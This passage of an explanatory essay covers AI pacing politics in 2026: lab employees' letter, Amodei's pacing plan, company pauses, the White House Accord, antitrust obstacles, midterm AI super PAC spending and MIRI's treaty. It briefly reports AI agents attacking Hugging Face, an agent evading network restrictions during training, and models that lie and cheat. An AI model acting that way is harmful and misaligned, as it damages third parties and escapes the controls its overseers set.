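Nobody has tested how quickly the industry would rebuild abroad. The construction forecasts suggest that other countries could not replace American building within a year or two, so a short domestic ban might leave some time before Leicht's worst outcome. A long ban would give those countries enough time to catch up, and the Sanders bill sets no time limit on its ban.

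Evidence about votes and construction would not settle the rest of the disagreement. Someone who thinks the present course probably ends in disaster has little to lose by disrupting it, even clumsily, whereas Leicht thinks the course is promising and wants to protect it. After the same failed safety audit, they would support different laws.

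## Laboratory staff and executives ask for a slower pace

Employees of AI companies influence how models are trained, unlike the officials who can block a data centre. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand of these employees asked for a way to slow AI development, and several chief executives soon called for something similar. Critics suspect that the executives mainly want to protect their companies' lead.

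### A request for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, days after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. It asks the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development, which developers also call recursive self-improvement, means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The signatories fear it could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them.

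The letter's signatories want governments to prepare the means of slowing down in case the world needs them. They do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. People could therefore sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, considers this one of the letter's main strengths. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

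The organisers had gathered most of the names in advance. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison reports 1,324 five days later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. An early tally reproduced by thezvi, which used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each workforce, suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. xAI was notably absent.

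Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed similarly about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. But a blunter letter would probably have lost many of the senior signatories, whose names made this one newsworthy.

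### What staff can do that outsiders cannot

Employees see models that the public never sees, including the kind of unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They can also withhold work that a company cannot easily replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse.

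Recruitment gives staff some influence too. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes this but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety work because they want to fit in.

This power has limits. After Google dropped Project Maven, Palantir took on much of the work, and a strike at one AI laboratory could similarly help its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* did not threaten a strike. Many employees also own shares or options that would lose value if their company fell behind.

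AI may further weaken the bargaining position of laboratory staff. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people lose influence once institutions no longer need their labour, and AI researchers could be among the first affected. If they want to use their bargaining power, they may have to do so before AI can replace them.

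### Dropped pledges and partial pauses

Anthropic once promised to pause development, whatever its rivals did, if it could not make its models adequately safe. It dropped that promise when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

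*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that by June Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that a company pausing alone would change who was in front without creating any wider process for deciding what to do next. In the two-developer game, a company takes this conditional position when its best reply is to copy its rival. The position is also convenient for a company that does not expect its rivals to stop, because it would not have to stop either.

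Since then, both OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, and its largest planned run | It started the largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | The pause on the training exercises lasted several weeks |
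| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra and made resumption depend on better safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | It plans to start pretraining in January if it is satisfied with its progress |

OpenAI's pauses were responses to its own accidents. The September pause came after an agent got past network restrictions during training. But Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's November delay. He wants at least six weeks to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment (how well its aims match its developers' intentions).

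A six-week delay matters at the current speed of progress. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, which implies growth of about 27% in six weeks. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But his rivals did not copy it. According to the same account, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

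### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gives two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack showed how badly a more capable swarm of agents might behave. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models lie and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. This resembles Bostrom's argument that safety research goes fastest when researchers can study the real system.

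His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outside evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and direct access to employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but not delete a finding because it was unfavourable. Infobae observes that this lets outsiders watch what the company does without slowing it down.

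Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India. Hassabis also expressed support, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That is true of dangers to the buyer, but less convincing for an attack on a third party such as Hugging Face, which was not the customer whose work the agents were doing.

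Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "a HOAX". His opposition left the second and third steps without the government support Amodei had said they needed.

In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit self-improvement and the general pace of development. The most specific limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

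Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 12 weeks under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, and about 12 to 18 months under the proposed law, which sets waits of 60 to 90 days. So the law might give Amodei the extra year he wants, but Anthropic's rule would not. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company could continue its research with older models during each wait.

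### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

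Each company promised four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- controls that monitor its models and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a board committee that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

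The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Its four promises also do not limit how fast anyone may train or release a model. This is probably why Zuckerberg, who had not accepted the call for pacing, could sign and praise it.

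The Accord could still become enforceable indirectly, because a company that copied its White House promises into its published safety plan could be fined under California's SB 53 for breaking them. The signatories also agreed that turning the promises into law later might make sense. At the signing, the vice president said the administration prefers for now to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

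### Who gains when everybody slows down

Many critics believe that a slower pace would mainly benefit the companies already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext to build a cartel.

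A joint slowdown can make a lead more valuable. If one company is six months ahead and everybody then works at half speed, its rival needs a year to reach the leader's present position, so the leader can sell a better product for twice as long. If the leader alone slows to half speed, the rival catches up after a year. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want rules for everybody and would do little by itself. So far Anthropic has done roughly that, though a company that sincerely feared the race might do the same.

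A large company can also afford the cost of complying with rules more easily than a new one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 1% of the $20 billion that xAI raised in one funding round. It would be 40% of revenue for a company making $500 million a year, the level at which SB 53's main duties begin. A smaller company would presumably need a cheaper evaluation, but some costs of a detailed inspection do not shrink with the size of the company.

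Smaller developers have complained about this. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". France's Mistral said some incumbents were asking for regulation designed to favour them, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*.

Developers of open-weight models have a further reason to worry, because a rule keeping new models out of capabilities research for 60 days might delay their models more than models that customers reach through a company's own servers. If Congress imposed such a rule, a company could not publish a new model during the 60 days, since anyone who downloaded it could start such research immediately. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but a rule that falls short of a ban can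 still hamper them.

The waiting period, which would apply to models that advance the frontier, might nevertheless help companies that are behind. If Congress defined the frontier as the best model anywhere, a company that was catching up would not have to wait, and the leader's advantage would shrink. If every company had to wait after exceeding its own previous best, leaders and followers would both slow down. Critics of Amodei's plan therefore have reason to ask which definition he supports.

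Antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition usually benefits consumers, but competition can also produce too much of something that harms people who neither buy nor sell it, such as pollution. If AI development endangers everybody, a slower pace could be good for the public even if it made Anthropic richer. But the companies should not choose the pace themselves, because the most profitable slowdown might be quite different from the safest one. This favours limits that a government sets and can change.

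One objection to government limits comes from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but not about the officials who would have the power to stop it. He expects large companies with many lawyers to end up writing the rules.

### When competitors may not agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm, a test called the rule of reason. But most agreements between competitors to limit output are illegal without any such weighing. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

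A company that pauses alone does not violate Section 1, because there is no agreement. Felstead describes a middle course in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests their models and tells all of them to stop if any model fails. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failure would still restrict its rivals' output. A promise to stop, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. The law therefore discourages the features that could make slowing down the better choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

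Safety might not be a valid legal defence for the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market, but a company that relied on this would risk years in court and triple damages.

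Some lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as part of a wider collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies harmed their case by talking about a slowdown, when they could have stressed joint safety procedures and treated later releases as a side effect.

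Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei's September essay. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they say the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Their complaint cites the executives' public replies to Amodei and the July letter as evidence. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs will have to show that a few supportive posts amounted to an agreement, though Musk's three-word reply did not commit him to anything specific.

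The companies have several possible ways to cooperate lawfully.

| Route | What it would permit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A federal law that orders developers to stop at set danger levels | A halt by every developer it covers | Congress has not passed one |
| An amended joint-research law | Agreed limits tied to specific dangers | The existing law excludes agreements that restrict output |
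| An exemption for sharing safety information | Exchange of warnings and defensive methods | It would not cover the pace of development or release dates |
| Guidance or a formal review by the Justice Department | More certainty about a particular plan | Customers and state governments could still sue |
| A standards body | Common safety tests | Each company would still have to decide for itself whether to stop |

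Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, regards a binding law as the cleanest solution for a pause, since obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy. The president's signature on a voluntary accord would probably not have the same effect. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices.

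Companies can break the law if they use a common standard to avoid competing on safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An AI standards body would therefore need to let any member exceed the standard.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express'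 *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That offer might be enough for sharing warnings about dangerous behaviour, but a collective limit on training would still need much firmer legal protection.

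### Telling restraint from self-interest

Outside evaluators are the companies' best answer to the charge that they only want to look responsible. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) finds Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors unconvincing, because supervisors can call on serious government penalties, while an evaluator invited by a company can at most embarrass it. thezvi adds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

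A billion-dollar contract also gives an evaluator a reason to keep its client happy, even if the client cannot edit its reports. The American Conservative doubts METR's independence, saying that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was nevertheless highly critical of OpenAI's agents. An equally critical report on Anthropic would be stronger evidence against favouritism.

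Anthropic has also accepted some limits that a company seeking only to protect its position might oppose. Amodei wants federal law to leave states free to set stricter rules, so Anthropic would lose the convenience of a single national standard. He does not want compliance with a new law to protect AI companies from lawsuits. Anthropic has also spent money on elections to support AI regulation. Each of these could still suit a large company that can afford lawyers, so none is conclusive evidence that Anthropic has other motives.

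An action is better evidence of a company's sincerity if a selfish company would probably not take it. Consider an observer who thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of selfish ones would admit evaluators, seeing the company do so raises the estimated chance that it is sincere only to 60%. If 50% of sincere companies but only 5% of selfish ones would extend a delay while a rival took their customers, seeing the company do that raises the chance to about 91%. These figures are illustrative, but by the same reasoning a signature on a voluntary accord should persuade almost nobody, because selfish companies would probably sign too.

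It is not yet clear that Anthropic's six-week delay was costly. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have expected safer models to sell better, or they may have been reacting to something else. The hold on new releases could cost more, because customers who want the strongest model can buy Google's.

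Anthropic will face a harder choice in January. Amodei has promised to delay pretraining again if the company's security and alignment work is behind schedule, even if Google has moved further ahead by then. Outsiders could judge that decision much better if Anthropic published beforehand what the new model's safeguards must achieve, and let its evaluators report whether the safeguards achieve it.

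## The 2026 midterm elections and the money on both sides

AI executives and investors also spent money to influence who would write their industry's rules. On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. One group of donors wanted Congress to regulate AI lightly, and another wanted stricter rules. Both used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

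### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a political spending network, launched in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It wants one light federal framework for AI that overrides stricter state laws. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, lists two partner committees: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC of the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, partly to warn other politicians, Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, then a senator from Ohio, who lost his seat.

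Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It also has separate committees for each party and a parent non-profit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, it listed the policies it expected the group to support: transparency about frontier models, a strong federal framework that does not pre-empt state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, export controls on chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The list did not include a pause, and Anthropic supported export controls in order to keep the United States ahead. By July, Anthropic (2026) was asking for more, including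 a way for governments to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, which would restrict a model's release but not its training.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future and similar groups. Meta has its own committees, which focus on state politics, and had put $110 million into them by February, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

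Reports differ on how much each network raised. In April, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July, Citation Needed could find only $75.8 million in the filings of Leading the Future's three super PACs. The larger figure seems to include pledges and money raised by an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI.

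Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News reports that Anthropic gave half, apparently because it compared both of Anthropic's gifts with a total that included only the first. Adding the second gift to the June total brings it to at least $100 million, which makes Anthropic's share at most 40%.

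### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's transparency law for frontier AI. He ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, a wealthy and safely Democratic part of Manhattan where the party's June primary effectively decided the seat. His platform included compulsory safety testing by independent bodies and a possible "kill switch" for AI development. Leading the Future chose him as the first candidate it would try to defeat.

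| Who paid | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher, his main rival | At least $10 million |
| Public First's Democratic committee | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded by AI workers and others in the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
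| Employees of AI companies | Direct gifts to Bores's campaign | More than $450,000 |

These figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, which reported that Lasher led by 39% to 35% with most votes counted. Other reports give different totals because they count different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives $21.3 million for the two main networks alone, while Transformer's total of more than $27 million includes the smaller committees. NDTV Profit reported after the November elections that Public First's share was $15 million.

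Lasher had been the favourite from the start, so the result is less of a victory for the industry than it looks. He was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and 31% on the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April and lost by about four.

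Bores gained ground while Leading the Future was attacking him, but this does not prove that the attacks helped him. The attacks brought him national publicity and sympathetic donors, but his supporters were also advertising heavily. Including Bloomberg's money, outside spending totalled about $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him, so the effects may largely have cancelled out. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked his past job at the data company Palantir, so voters they persuaded were not necessarily rejecting AI regulation.

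Leading the Future also wanted to frighten other politicians, but the attempt probably harmed the super PAC itself. Public First Action reported raising $20 million in ten days around the primary, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a promised second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Lasher promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had spent money on the race. He also supports a national moratorium on building data centres.

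### What the November results can show

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |
| Success rate | 85–90% | 59% |

These totals, which NDTV Profit reported in the week of the election, do not show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because many of its candidates were in seats they could hardly lose. Suppose, for illustration, that Leading the Future won 39 of 40 safe seats and two of eight contested ones, while Public First won all five of its safe seats and five of 12 contested ones. These invented figures match the real totals of 41 and 10 wins, but Public First would have won 42% of its contested races and Leading the Future only 25%.

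Both networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Giving money to a likely winner seldom changes the result, but it may help the donor get a hearing later.

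Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* puts the amount at over $2 million, counting only spending by American Mission. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also counts spending by Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. Graham lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

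Many other Republicans also lost unexpectedly. Trump's approval rating in early exit polls was 38%, and Democrats won in places where they had not won for years. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two House candidates who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Several Republicans supported by Public First lost too, while its Democrats did better. To measure what either network achieved, a researcher would have to compare its candidates with others from the same party in similar districts, and nobody seems to have done this yet.

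Guardrails Alliance has a better record, but it chose only a few races. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar amount against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Gomez lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group supported with another $300,000. The national swing again contributed to Flint's defeat, but it could not have helped much against a Democrat like Gomez.

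Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, to the next House. The winners backed by Leading the Future are less predictable. The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

The advertisements rarely asked voters to choose a policy on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups ran advertisements that did not mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", and Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who won with advertisements like these cannot claim that voters approved of either light or strict regulation.

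### What voters want from AI policy

Opinion polls are a better guide to what voters think, and they show that AI is unpopular. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports from the same poll that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor, a total of 56%. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes the same 56% as answering a question about "AI and data centers". The difference matters because someone may object to a data centre near their home without having a view on how fast companies should train models.

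That 56% also overstates how many votes AI decided, because voters could name as many major factors as they liked. About nine in ten named government corruption, and roughly as many named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When pollsters asked for the single most important issue, voters put the economy first and the state of democracy second. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted Republican (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

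In a Pew Research Center poll from August 2024, before the campaign, 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. By September 2025, about half of American adults told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line*.

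In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. This is the most useful result for people who want to restrain the AI race. But respondents did not have to weigh safety rules against delays to medical cures or the risk of China taking the lead, so support might fall if Gallup mentioned those drawbacks. Gallup also presented slower development as an acceptable side effect of safety rules, while supporters of a pause want it for its own sake.

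*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey, published in the last week of the campaign, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A majority may therefore share the campaigners' aim, though sharing it is different from choosing a candidate because of it.

Voters' explanations suggest more ordinary concerns. Researchers surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2026 and found that 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports the reasons they gave in their own words. The environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15% and utility costs by 10%. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its companies, and some of them may have been thinking of jobs or privacy. Opponents of data centres were more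 likely to support Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but the survey cannot show that data centres changed anyone's vote.

Candidates also linked AI to other causes. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, campaigned for children's safety online and phone-free schools. Sherrod Brown, whom the crypto industry had helped to defeat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat in Ohio with a campaign that emphasised data centres. The Georgia senator Jon Ossoff was closer in his views to the campaigners for restraint. In his victory speech he attacked technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their products could cause human extinction.

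Supporters of regulation have called the election a mandate. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) is more sceptical, and points out that 21 of the successful local measures against data centres were in Ohio alone. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, describes Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues matter most. Voters therefore gave Congress permission to regulate AI more strictly, even if development slows as a result, but did not instruct it to stop the race. Congress could satisfy many of them with cheaper electricity, protection for children and help for displaced workers, while companies kept training stronger models as fast as before.

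### A check that an AI company pays for

One democratic objection to the campaign for stricter rules is that Anthropic helps fund it. Citizens need independent groups to hold powerful companies to account. If a leading AI company is the largest known donor to the main group asking for regulation, it can influence which rules that group considers reasonable. For example, Anthropic might support transparency requirements that it already meets, but not a law that would stop it from training its next model. Politicians who rely on the group for support would then have reason to avoid the stricter law, even if their voters wanted it.

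Anthropic denies that the policies it supports are for its own benefit, and says effective regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself. It barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence any candidate's election. The non-profit's super PACs have therefore depended on other donors, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money.

This restriction protects the group's independence less than it seems to. A non-profit of this kind may spend money on elections as long as that is not its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can lawfully spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. It would still have to raise that money, but without Anthropic's gifts it would have to spend more of it on education.

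Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after a journalist asked whether the February gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Until then, politicians and other donors could believe that Public First had a rich company's money to spend on campaigns, which probably made it more influential. By spring the non-profit had also passed its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name, even though it lists transparency among its main goals, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

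Public First's defenders can reply that Leading the Future is also funded by the industry, with money from OpenAI's president and from investors who profit when AI companies grow quickly. If supporters of regulation refused all industry money, candidates would hear mainly from opponents of regulation. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. In the spring, Leading the Future named its donors more fully than Public First did, but it has since routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

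The reply explains why Public First accepts the money but does not make the group independent. Two companies with different commercial interests can expose each other's weak arguments, but they may also agree on things that the public rejects. NDTV Profit describes both networks as enthusiastic promoters of AI, and neither campaigned to stop the race. People who wanted a pause therefore had no large funder in this election, though the press often called it a contest between AI safety and AI speed. Public First could answer part of the objection by naming all its donors and supporting some rules that Anthropic opposes.

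### What the new Congress plans

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and several have said they will act on AI. Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the progressive caucus in the House, wants the new majority to make it a "top priority" to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Democrats can act most quickly through investigations, because committees can demand documents and testimony without Republican votes or the president's signature. They could ask companies what they know about dangerous behaviour in models they have not released.

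New laws will be harder to pass. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and won her primary with Public First's help, promises to regulate chatbots and seek federal standards on transparency and accountability. Lori Trahan wants federal safety rules that states may exceed. Some Democrats whom Leading the Future supported are more cautious. Jimmy Panetta of California wants a federal law that preserves "American innovation and competitiveness", while McAdams wants federal guardrails because AI "could also destroy our kids".

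Any such law will also need some Republican votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks members now fear angry voters much more than the industry's money. They will soon face both pressures again, because Leading the Future plans to spend in the 2028 elections and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose the candidates Leading the Future supports.

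## The proposed treaty against superintelligence, and the objection from liberty

Unlike either of the main AI funding networks in the midterm elections, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, wants to stop the race. Four members of its staff have written the most detailed plan for a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains 15 draft articles for the United States and China to adopt first and other countries to join. The ban would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. MIRI published a *Summary* (2026) of the same text in May. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the paper in July, they still conceded in the abstract that the political will for such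 an agreement did not exist.

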